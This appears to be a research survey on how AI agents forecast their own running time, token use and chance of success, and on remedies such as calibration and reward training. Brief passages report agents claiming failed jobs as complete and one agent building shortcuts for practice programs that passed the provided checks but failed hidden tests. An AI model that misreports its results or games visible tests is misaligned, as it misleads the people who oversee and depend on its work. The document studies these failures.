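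An experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko supports the idea that agents have no reliable inner clock. On 23 tasks, they asked the three main agents how long the run they had just finished had taken. With the session's history available, Sol's typical error was only 7%, but the history contained many clues, such as file timestamps and reports of how long a test had taken. After the researchers removed these clues, Sol's answers were off by a typical factor of 5.4, and Astra's and Fable's by about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions. On the other tasks, all three agents were off by a factor of two or less, so they may still be able to infer something about the running time from the length of the history.

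Lacking a clock explains why agents' forecasts of time are inaccurate, but not why they are too long. To overestimate, agents must also assume that they are slower than they are. The blog post conjectures that models underestimate how fast they write. According to the later paper, possible sources of agents' time estimates include assumptions about speed and typical tool durations learned from training data, but its experiments can't distinguish between them.

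Agents seem to assume a slow pace, plausibly because their training text describes how long tasks take people. People have written a great deal about how long it takes to fix a bug or build a website, and until recently a person always did the work. Much less has been written about how many tokens such work takes, so there is no similar human figure to raise token forecasts. The wording test is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly, for example by training otherwise identical models on text with and without human durations.

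Low token forecasts look more like the human planning fallacy. If an agent bases its forecast on reading the code, making the change and running the tests, it leaves out the failed attempts in between. The repeated viewing and editing in runs that used many tokens fits this explanation, and so do GPT-4o's underestimates for its ten-minute runs. But Bai and colleagues told their agents to consider how many rounds of debugging they would need, and the forecasts were still too low. People who think of obstacles don't always predict later finish times either. It isn't known whether the agents expected too few rounds or underestimated how many tokens each round would use.

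An agent may also leave out the text that it rereads. This would explain why forecasts of input tokens were the furthest off in coding, but not why forecasts of output tokens were also too low. Nor would it explain why the models in *BAGEN*, which counts only the new tokens at each turn, underestimated what they needed. Nobody has yet separated the two errors by asking agents how many calls they expect to make and how long they expect the conversation to become.

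The planning fallacy requires knowing that similar tasks took longer, so even the low token forecasts aren't strictly a case of it. An agent that starts a new session with no record of its earlier token use lacks that knowledge, as a person does when attempting a kind of task for the first time. Showing the agent that record before it forecasts would test whether it ignores its earlier token use, as people ignore their past experience, or has just never seen it.

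## Why forecasts of one's own success run high

Students finish work later than they expect, and agents usually complete fewer tasks than they expect. Wishful thinking is one possible reason. Others come from the arithmetic of long tasks and of choosing between plans, which could mislead both people and agents.

### Small errors over many steps

If an agent has probability $p$ of getting each step of a task right, and the steps are independent, it has probability $p^n$ of getting all $n$ right. Over 50 steps, an agent that is right 99% of the time per step succeeds about 61% of the time, and one that is right 98% of the time succeeds about 36% of the time. An agent that believes its per-step rate is 99% when it is really 98% will therefore overestimate its chance of success by about 24 points. The one-point error is hard to notice because it amounts to one extra mistake in a hundred steps.

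Errors in judging the chance of success at each step raise the average forecast slightly, even when the errors themselves average to zero. Suppose a task has 50 independent steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and a forecaster is equally likely to judge that chance as 97% or 99%. The forecasts for the whole task are then 22% and 61%, which average 41%, about 5 points above the true 36%.

Agents can repair some of their mistakes. If an agent errs on a share $e$ of its steps and repairs a share $r$ of those errors, its chance of success becomes

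$$\bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

An agent that makes errors on 2% of steps has a 61% chance of succeeding at a 50-step task if it repairs half of its errors, and a 90% chance if it repairs nine in ten. If it expects to repair nine in ten but repairs only half, it will overestimate its chance of success by about 30 percentage points. Agents do miss many of their own errors. When Zeng and colleagues gave agents chains of programming jobs, the agents reported about half of their failed jobs as complete without mentioning a shortcoming.

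Errors on different steps are rarely independent, and this can make an agent more likely to finish a task than its average accuracy per step suggests. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half its tasks and errs on 4% of the steps in the other half. It gets 98% of steps right on average. If each task has 50 steps, a forecaster who treated the steps as independent would multiply 98% by itself 50 times and predict that the agent completes about 36% of its tasks. It actually completes about 56%, because all its errors fall in the same half of the tasks.

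*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. This matters for an agent that is trying to recover from a mistake, but it doesn't change the result if a single mistake ruins the task.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents' long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline rather than an established law. In one benchmark it reviews, agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop, and it rarely recovered. An agent that imagined a typical run would expect a profit, and its forecast would be too high if it left out the runs that collapse.

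People overestimate the chance that separate events will all happen, even in simple cases. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, showed 29 students 40 draws from each of five boxes of solid and striped marbles. The students then estimated the chance of drawing, say, a solid marble from one box and a striped marble from another. Their estimates were 18 percentage points too high on average. After 40 more draws from each box, the correlation between the estimates and the true chances rose from 0.41 to 0.62, but the estimates were still 17 percentage points too high.

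Most of the students seem to have taken something like a weighted average of the two chances, with more weight on the lower one. With a weight of 0.8 on the lower chance, 50% and 80% combine to 56%, but the correct answer is 40%. The error would be far larger over a long task, since the average of fifty steps at 98% is still 98%. In a second experiment, people's overestimates shrank when Nilsson and colleagues gave them memory aids for the separate chances.

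In the first experiment, about half of the joint estimates were higher than the estimate for one of the two events alone, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Language models seldom make this mistake. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models made it on 0% to 10% of the English items. But a model can avoid it and still be much too optimistic, for example by forecasting a 70% chance of completing fifty steps that each have a 98% chance of success. A better test for agents would be to lengthen a task without making its steps harder and see whether their overconfidence grows.

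### Durations with a long tail

A two-day job can't finish more than two days early, but it can finish two weeks late. Durations are therefore skewed, and the average is longer than the typical case. A common model for this is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The ratio of the mean to the median is then

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

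For $\sigma = 0.8$, the mean is about 1.38 times the median. If someone correctly forecasts a median of ten days for many such jobs, the jobs will take about 13.8 days on average.

The effect is stronger when a forecast adds up several parts. Suppose ten jobs are done one after another, each with a median duration of one day and the same skew. If their durations are independent, all ten will be finished within ten days only about one time in six, even though each job has an even chance of taking no more than a day.

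Skew could explain much of the students' lateness in the studies by Buehler and colleagues, where they met between 29% and 44% of their forecasts. Someone who forecasts the median should meet half, but someone who forecasts the most likely duration, the peak of the curve, would meet only 21% with $\sigma = 0.8$. The students may have chosen something in between, or added up typical times. But skew doesn't explain why they were 74% sure of finishing their school projects on time, since nobody who meant the forecast as a typical case should be much more than 50% sure.

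Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that most of agents' forecasts of their own running times were too long, whereas skew would make them too short on average. Skew may still contribute to agents' low token forecasts, since a few runs use many times more tokens than the rest.

Skew can also make forecasts of success too high when a job has a time limit. A job with a median of an hour looks safe with a limit of 90 minutes, but with $\sigma = 0.8$ it would overrun about 31% of the time. Running out of time doesn't seem to be a major cause of failure for current agents. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, with limits of 4 to 18 hours. Only 7% of runs reached the limit without a final submission from the agent.

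### Choosing the plan that looks best

A planner might have ten plans to choose from, each with a true 50% chance of success, and estimate each chance with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimates are unbiased, but the planner will choose the plan with the highest estimate, which is probably high because its error is large and positive. On average, the highest of ten such estimates is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen plan will look about 65% likely to succeed. With three plans, the figure would be about 58%.

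*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The effect shrinks when the plans really differ, because a clearly better plan will usually look best despite the errors. Suppose the true chances also vary around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best-looking of ten plans will then look 72% likely to succeed, and its true chance will average 61%. Choosing it is better than choosing at random, which would succeed half the time, but the forecast is 11 points too high.

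Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". It moves each estimate towards the average for plans of that kind, and further when the estimates are noisy. In this example the correction halves the distance from 50%, which lowers the 72% to 61% but doesn't change which plan is chosen.

A run of disappointing results therefore doesn't prove that the planner was irrational. Someone can judge every plan fairly and choose the right one, yet still be disappointed on average. The mistake is to take the chosen plan's estimate at face value, which is harder to excuse in someone whose chosen plans have often disappointed them, as in the planning fallacy. An agent without a record of its earlier runs could still lower its estimate, because the estimate for a chosen plan tends to be too high.

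Selection alone is unlikely to explain the largest errors. The students who forecast their school projects were overconfident by 37 points. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate from ten equally good plans would produce that much overconfidence only if the estimates had errors of about 24 points. Those students also hadn't chosen their projects from a list, although they may have imagined several ways of doing the work and based their forecasts on the most promising.

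Most of the human evidence comes from other kinds of choice. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) cites earlier research that found the effect in managers' decisions and in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect directly in AI systems. They had small Qwen models write four new versions of their own instructions at a time, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test questions. After many rounds with a set of 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the difference was only 1 to 5 points. Although these are test scores rather than forecasts, an agent that used such a score to forecast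 its accuracy on new questions would be overconfident by the same amount.

### Tests that cover only the familiar cases

In the experiment by Cole and colleagues, agents could test their work on a set of provided cases but were scored on other cases they never saw. The score ran from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimate of the best achievable result. After each run, the same model read the record of the work and forecast the hidden score. Each of the 14 models forecast too high on average, by 13 to 40 points, with a mean of 21. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the hidden score 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it in only 55% of the runs.

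The agents' work scored 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, but they predicted a difference of only 5.5 points. They seem to have judged their work mostly by the cases they could test.

Lucky results on the provided cases probably explain little of the difference. In nine tasks, the provided cases were of the same kind as the hidden ones, and in five of those, scores on the two sets differed by at most about 3 points, even after hours of testing and revision. The differences were larger where the hidden cases tested something new, or where an agent had fitted its work too closely to the examples. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, had to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of Python, and built shortcuts for individual practice programs when it should have improved the interpreter that runs them all. Across the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every provided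 check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

The same tests were much more useful for choosing between attempts. Of a model's eight attempts at a task, the one that scored best on the provided cases beat a random attempt by 6.4 points on the hidden cases, about half the gain from a perfect choice. As in the example with ten plans, an estimate can be useful for choosing between options even when it is far too high as a forecast.

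In half of the runs, the agent mentioned the risk that its work might not carry over to new cases, but its forecasts in those runs were as inflated as in the rest.

Benchmarks add another kind of selection. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a leading agent already did well, and they note that this partly explains the low scores. Suppose an agent completes 80% of ordinary jobs and can't tell them apart from the harder jobs in a benchmark, of which it completes 30%. Its forecasts of 80% would be well calibrated in ordinary use but 50 points too high on the benchmark. Some of the overconfidence that researchers report may therefore come from how they choose tasks. The agent would still be failing to recognize hard tasks, but that wouldn't mean it overrates itself everywhere. Task selection can't explain the students' optimism, because nobody had chosen their essays and lab reports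 for difficulty.

### Whether a model knows its own chances best

A forecaster that knows little about itself has to rely on something else, such as how plausible the work looks, and that can push its forecast up. The lack of self-knowledge alone doesn't make forecasts too high, since the forecaster could give its overall success rate as the forecast for every task.

One such influence is a tendency to give flattering answers about oneself. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would behave in various harmful ways, and how often "capable AI agents in general" would. The models gave rates 15 points lower for themselves. The questions were about conduct, so the result only hints that models also flatter themselves when they forecast their success.

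Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models favor their own work by having two models judge each other's patches for 25 tasks. They averaged the forecasts that the patches would succeed.

| Judge | Patches by GPT-5.2-Codex | Patches by Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

Both models rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. The simplest reading is that both found GPT's patches about 20 points more convincing. If a patch's appeal and a judge's leniency add up, favoritism adds only about 2 points to a model's rating of its own patches. GPT's patches may have deserved some of the preference, since GPT completed 35% of the full set of 100 tasks and Gemini 22%. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favoritism can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

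An agent that has designed a piece of work may not forecast its outcome better than an outsider. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models read recent research papers and propose 415 small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the model that proposed it set a threshold and forecast the chance that the result would pass. Other agents then ran the experiments. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 for always giving the average pass rate. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the written proposals, scored just 0.006 worse, well within the margin of error.

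All six models also judged each other's proposals. A fresh copy of the model that wrote the proposals was the most accurate of the six judges for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but the least accurate or tied for least accurate for three other models. The proposals had to be detailed enough for another agent to carry out, which may have removed some of the designer's advantage. The forecasts of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low on average.

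Tests on single questions give similar results. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two large models to predict which exam questions Llama 3 70B would answer correctly. Llama's own predictions were correct 77.6% of the time, and those of Qwen2.5 72B, trained on the same record, 78.2%. When both models could also see Llama's answers, Qwen predicted better than Llama, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

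A model's special knowledge of itself could be hard to detect because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested for this knowledge with probes that predicted a model's success from either its own internal activity or another model's. Over all questions, both kinds of probe did about equally well. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5%, similar to the small advantage Kadavath and colleagues had found in their trivia experiment. On maths problems it gave none. A model can contain some information about whether it has learned a particular fact, but it seems to contain nothing comparable about whether a chain of reasoning will come out right.

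Research on models' predictions of their own behavior, rather than their success, is more divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behavior did better than a second model trained on the same behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their later behavior more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models were each trained on the other's behavior, and they predicted it as well as the models trained on their own behavior did.

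There may be little about a model's chances of success that only the model could know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in their capability test was specific to the individual model, because models found the same subjects hard.

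## What makes self-forecasts more accurate

If an agent can know little about its chances of success that an outsider couldn't, a record of how its earlier runs ended may help it forecast more than further reflection would. Psychologists have tried to get people to base forecasts on their past results and to look harder for what could go wrong, and both methods have counterparts for agents. Researchers can also train a model to forecast by rewarding accuracy over thousands of attempts.

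Lowering every forecast by the same amount can remove overconfidence, but a remedy improves discrimination only if it lowers forecasts more for tasks that will fail than for tasks that will succeed. Most remedies tested so far lower forecasts, but few clearly improve discrimination.

### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference class forecasting is a formal way of taking the outside view. Friesdorf, following Flyvbjerg, describes three steps. First, the forecaster chooses a group of past projects that is large enough to give meaningful statistics but similar enough to the new project to be comparable. The forecaster then collects their outcomes and estimates where the new project will probably fall among them.

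Suppose a consultant expects to write a report in six days. Her last ten similar reports took 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 16 and 22 days. Only one took six days or less. The median is 9.5 days, which is a fair forecast for a typical report. If the client wants a date she will meet four times out of five, she should promise 13 days, since eight of the ten took no longer than that. She should depart from these figures only if she has good evidence that the new report is unusual.

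Without such evidence, every report in the group gets the same forecast. The forecasts will be about right on average, but they won't help the consultant tell which report will run late. They can only distinguish between groups, such as short and long reports.

Planners first applied the method in 2004, to transport projects, and later used it for dams, sports arenas, and oil and gas projects. The American Planning Association recommended it in 2005 for use alongside traditional forecasts. Friesdorf cites tests in which it reduced time and cost overruns on large construction projects, as do Wiese and colleagues. An overrun is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a larger budget shrinks the cost overrun even if the project costs just as much.

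Individuals rarely keep such records, but they may remember that they tend to finish late. Friesdorf found that this knowledge alone did not make their next forecast less optimistic. In one study, 186 students said they finished projects later than forecast 36% of the time and earlier 25% of the time. Some were asked about this before forecasting a new project and others afterward. Among those whose projects had deadlines, the students asked before forecasting expected to finish in 12.1 days on average and the others in 11.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps the students thought they ran too slightly late to need a correction.

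Four more studies used a more structured procedure. Participants listed several similar projects and how many days before or after their original forecast they had finished each one. In the fullest version, they then saw the average of these differences and were told to use it unless they had better information. The table shows how early or late people finished, on average, relative to their forecasts.

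| Study | Ordinary forecast | Forecast from past projects |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 1.2 days late | 0.4 days late |
| Fourth | 1.3 days late | 0.5 days early |
| Fifth | 0.7 days late | 0.2 days late |
| Sixth | 0.7 days late | 0.4 days early |

The fifth study provides the weakest evidence, because a software fault lost the forecasts from two of its four groups that worked from past projects.

The procedure mostly moved predicted finishing times later without making forecasts better at distinguishing quick projects from slow ones. In the sixth study, ordinary forecasts correlated at 0.44 with actual finishing times, while forecasts in the four groups that worked from past projects correlated at 0.09 to 0.50. The spread of errors was also similar, with a standard deviation of 2.4 days for ordinary forecasts and 2.1 to 2.6 days for the others. How late people remembered finishing past projects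 barely correlated with when they finished the new one. Friesdorf suggests that the procedure may work through a "blunt, uncalibrated adjustment process".

Some of the adjustment may also come from people guessing what the researcher wanted. In the fifth study, participants who simply made a second forecast moved it 0.3 days later on average. Those who considered past projects between forecasts moved theirs 0.6 days later, but the difference was not significant.

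### Using an agent's record

An agent's record can be much better than a person's memory, because the harness can log the outcome, duration and token count of every run. Someone still has to give this log to each new session. The evidence is mixed on whether models use it well. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, seeing earlier failures made some models less overconfident but not others.

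A user can also apply the record directly. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35% of the software tasks in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, and its own advance forecasts had a Brier score of 0.33. A forecast of 35% for every task would have scored

$$0.35 \times 0.65 \approx 0.23$$

The same method would have improved Claude's score from 0.34 to 0.20 and Gemini's from 0.77 to 0.17. Nobody knows the exact success rate beforehand, but estimating GPT's rate from 20 earlier tasks of the same kind would worsen its expected score by only about 0.01.

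As in reference class forecasting, a single success rate can't distinguish between tasks. Using it as the forecast for every task would give an AUROC of 0.5, though the models' own advance forecasts reached only 0.53 to 0.64. The user also has to choose comparable cases, as in reference class forecasting, because an agent may succeed much more often on routine repairs than on difficult ones.

### Planning backward and in parts

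Project managers often recommend backward planning, which means starting from the finished task and working back to the present. Someone planning an essay, for example, might start with handing it in, then ask what must happen just before that. In four experiments, Wiese and colleagues compared backward planning with forward planning and with planning where people weren't told which direction to use. The table shows how long before the deadline people expected to finish.

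| Task | Backward | Forward | No direction given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for an imagined date | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Imagined 12-page paper | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Students' own projects | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Online participants' own projects | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

Backward planners consistently expected to finish closer to the deadline. Only the last experiment checked when people actually finished. Among the 125 who had finished by the follow-up two weeks later, forecasts were too early by 0.2 days for backward planners, 1.9 days for forward planners and 1.2 days for those given no direction.

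Later forecasts account for only part of this improvement. Among those who finished, the backward planners' forecasts were just 0.2 days later than those of the group given no direction, but they finished almost 0.9 days sooner. Compared with forward planners, they forecast 1.1 days later and finished 0.7 days sooner. Wiese and colleagues attribute the smaller bias to the forecasts because the differences in finishing times were not statistically significant, but among those who finished, the differences in forecasts were not significant either. The averages also leave out 36 people who answered the follow-up but hadn't finished projects due within the two weeks, so all three groups were probably more optimistic than these figures suggest.

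Backward planning may slightly improve people's ability to tell quick projects from slow ones. In the last experiment, someone who forecast finishing a day earlier than another person finished only about 0.3 days earlier on average. The figure was about 0.44 days for backward planners and 0.23 for the rest, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Backward planning was supposed to draw attention to steps and obstacles that people usually overlook. When Wiese and colleagues pooled the four experiments, backward planners listed slightly more steps and expected more obstacles, but in the last experiment alone they did neither. They also tended to forecast later starting dates, but they didn't consistently forecast more hours of work. Forecasts of working hours in the last experiment were already accurate on average, at 17.4 hours against an actual 17.3. The method therefore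 seems to correct mainly for interruptions and late starts. Because an agent's running time is all working time, backward planning would have to help it in some other way, for example by exposing a missing step.

Another approach is to break the task into parts before forecasting, which psychologists call unpacking. Kruger and Evans reported in 2004 that it reduced people's underestimates. But Wiese and colleagues describe mixed results in other studies, with less benefit when a task has few parts, has easy parts, or is far in the future. If unpacking lengthens forecasts most for complicated tasks, it might help people tell long tasks from short ones as well as reduce their average error.

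Listing the steps of a task is not enough by itself to make a forecast accurate. The forward planners also wrote out their steps, and in the last experiment their forecasts were still much too early. The agents that Bai and colleagues studied forecast their token use separately for each stage of a repair, and their forecasts were still too low.

### Telling the forecaster to look for bugs

Agents can look for problems in finished work as well as in a plan. Kaddour and colleagues compared an ordinary review, in which they asked how likely a patch was to be correct, with one in which they first told the reviewer to find bugs, edge cases and gaps.

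One patch was meant to add another digital library's identifier to search results in OpenLibrary, an online catalog. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change that added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch, and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that the function assembling the results would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. The prompt doesn't always have such a large effect. For the faulty login-service patch, the ordinary reviewer's forecast was 92% and the bug hunter's was 85%.

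| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Fall in forecasts for patches that worked | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Fall in forecasts for patches that failed | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

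Asking the models to look for bugs improved calibration for all three. GPT's forecasts fell by almost the same amount whether the patch worked or not, so the prompt made GPT more cautious without helping it recognize bad patches. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell more for failed patches, as expected if the models were finding real bugs. But with only 100 tasks, this difference was not statistically significant for either model.

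The bug-hunting review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one. Its Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Even so, each model would have scored better by giving its overall success rate for every task.

Kaddour and colleagues also tried combining the advance forecast with the ordinary review. Using the lower of the two estimates improved GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 but left its AUROC almost unchanged at 0.57. Using the higher estimate gave GPT and Claude their best AUROCs in the experiment, 0.68 and 0.65, but also their worst calibration. If these AUROCs hold up on more tasks, a user could rank the patches by the higher estimate and then recalibrate it.

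### Rescaling the forecasts

If an agent has completed only 35% of the tasks it rated at about 70%, a user can read its next 70% as 35%. Rescaling applies this correction to every forecast. A common version, called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to past forecasts and outcomes:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b f)}}$$

Here $f$ is the agent's forecast, and $a$ and $b$ are the values that make the new forecasts fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. With $a = -1.4$ and $b = 1$, for example, a forecast of 50% becomes 29% and a forecast of 90% becomes 38%. If $b$ is positive, the forecasts stay in the same order, so their AUROC doesn't change.

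Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the forecasts from GPT's ordinary reviews, which reduced their ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when GPT looked for bugs. They do not say whether they tested the fitted curve on tasks they had not used to fit it. If they used the same tasks for both, an ECE near zero is unsurprising. Fitting makes the average forecast equal the success rate, and because GPT's reviews barely distinguished good patches from bad ones, the curve would be nearly flat and give most patches a forecast close to that rate, 35%.

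The ECE of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence of how well the curve would work on new tasks. The correction could also go out of date when the model, harness or difficulty of the work changes. But when GPT looked for bugs, its forecasts fell about equally for good and bad patches, which supports the conclusion that the prompt mainly lowered their overall level. A user with a record of past results could lower the forecasts with less computation by rescaling them.

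### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Training can build the correction into the model itself, provided that the reward favors honest forecasts. The Brier score does. If an agent has a true chance $p$ of success and forecasts $c$, its penalty is $(1-c)^2$ when it succeeds and $c^2$ when it fails. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = c^2 - 2pc + p = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $c = p$, because the agent's forecast doesn't affect $p(1-p)$.

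A penalty equal to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would not have this property. An agent with a 70% chance of success would have an expected penalty of $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ if it forecast 70%, but only 0.30 if it forecast 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate its chances.

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with a reward of 1 minus the Brier penalty. The model acted in three text environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, text-adventure games in TextWorld and simulated online shopping in WebShop. At each step, it chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole run would succeed. The first round of training was offline, using recordings of the untrained model's runs. The table shows how well various signals predicted success on held-out recordings after this round, as measured by AUROC.

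| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Untrained model's certainty about its words | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Training made stated confidence much more informative, but simpler signals were often as good. The third row measures how strongly the untrained model favored particular next words over the alternatives. In ALFWorld, this measure predicted success better than the trained forecasts did. The step number and output length were even better predictors in ALFWorld and TextWorld. After Hathidara removed what step number and output length could explain, the trained forecasts still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained ones were close to chance. The trained model had therefore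 learned more than how far along a run was.

Rewarding accurate confidence seemed to matter more than the exact reward used. In WebShop, six rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training on the task alone. One of the six was the plain-distance reward that encourages exaggeration. The comparison doesn't show whether all six also produce well-calibrated forecasts.

Hathidara also trained the model online, as it worked in ALFWorld, using four tasks at a time and six attempts at each. On new tasks, its ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, while its success rate stayed at about 20%.

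Most of that improvement came from learning how rarely runs succeed. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs usually lasted longer. The model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always forecasting 5.7% would give an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained versions' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054, at best 0.010 lower than that constant forecast.

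The forecasts from the first three steps are better evidence of discrimination, because the step number carries almost no information about the outcome that early. Their AUROC rose from 0.69 before training to between 0.74 and 0.79 afterward. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Training mainly made the model better at recognizing which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared whole tasks by their average early confidence, the AUROC was 0.83 before training and between 0.85 and 0.90 afterward. The AUROC for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task did not reliably improve, going from 0.61 to between 0.59 and 0.66. The training method may explain the difference. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down from the first step of every attempt. This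 teaches the model to recognize a hard task, but gives it no successful attempt to compare with the failed ones.

In the first three steps of TextWorld attempts, the model became slightly better at telling those that would succeed from those that would fail, but the improvement disappeared over the full runs. A version trained only to write its confidence in the required format did about as well in those early steps, so the improvement may have little to do with rewarding accuracy.

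### Training forecasts of the remaining budget

*BAGEN* trained a model to predict whether a run could still succeed within its token budget and, if so, how many more tokens it would need. The first step was to train Qwen2.5-7B on examples of correct answers for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The model's accuracy on the yes-or-no question of whether success was still possible rose from 25.5% to about 90%.

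They interpret this as a sign that the model already had the ability and needed to learn how to express it. That may be part of the explanation, but a model can also score well on such a question by learning which answer is more common. Longer training made the model declare more runs impossible, and accuracy alone can't show whether it became more pessimistic in general or better at recognizing which runs will fail.

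Forecasting the number of tokens was harder. The model's ranges contained the true number 10.5% of the time before training, and 47% of the time after training on examples and then with a reward for accurate, narrow ranges. The middle of the range was typically off by 28%.

Wider ranges can contain the true token count more often while making the middle of the range less accurate. Models trained on examples with ranges 1,000 tokens wide captured the true count more than 90% of the time, but the middle of the range was typically off by 170%. With ranges 100 tokens wide, they captured it 47% of the time, and the typical error was 49%. Ranges that are too wide are therefore of little use to someone setting a budget, even if they usually contain the true count.

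Results varied widely between tasks and models. After training, the predicted ranges contained the true figure 57% of the time for search questions and 79% of the time for costs in the simulated warehouse. They never contained it for software repairs, or for two other small models trained on Sokoban. Training with the reward but without examples first failed completely. The model either declared every run impossible or gave answers in an invalid format.

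The training also transferred poorly. On a task they hadn't trained on, the models earned only 17% to 36% as much reward as on their own task. The model trained on search questions gave most of its Sokoban forecasts in the correct format, but none of its ranges contained the true number of tokens.

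## When a poor self-forecast harms the plan

Better self-forecasts require records, computation or training, and are worth that effort only when they improve a decision. If a team lets an agent try any bug it has at least a 10% chance of fixing, learning that the chance is 60% rather than 80% doesn't help, because the team would let the agent try either way.

### The threshold behind a decision

Suppose a job pays $G$ for success and costs $L$ for failure, while declining it pays nothing. If the chance of success is $p$, the expected gain from accepting is

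$$pG - (1-p)L = (G+L)\left(p - \frac{L}{G+L}\right)$$

The job is therefore worth taking when $p$ is above $L/(G+L)$. This threshold is 50% when the loss from failure equals the gain from success, and rises to 90% when the loss is nine times the gain.

In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro reviewed its finished patches and put their chance of working at 77% on average, but only 22% worked. If an agent with those figures earned $1 for each working patch it submitted and paid $1 for each faulty one, it would expect to gain an average of 54 cents per patch but would lose 56 cents.

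An agent that forecasts a 77% success rate when its actual rate is 22% makes a wrong decision only if the threshold for submitting a patch lies between the two. If a working patch pays $9 and a faulty one costs $1, the threshold is 10%. The agent rightly submits its patches, though it gains an average of $1.20 per patch instead of the $6.70 it expected. If a working patch pays $1 and a faulty one costs $9, the threshold is 90%, and the agent rightly submits nothing.

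The formula also gives the average loss from a wrong decision, which depends on how far the true chance of success is from the threshold. If an agent gains $1 for success and loses $1 for failure, taking a job with a 45% chance of success loses it only 10 cents on average, however confident it was.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same reasoning to an agent that can act on its own answer or hand the decision to a person. If a wrong answer costs four times as much as the person's time, the agent should act only when it is more than 75% sure. They prove that if the agent's forecasts are always too high or too low by the same amount, the expected cost rises with that amount.

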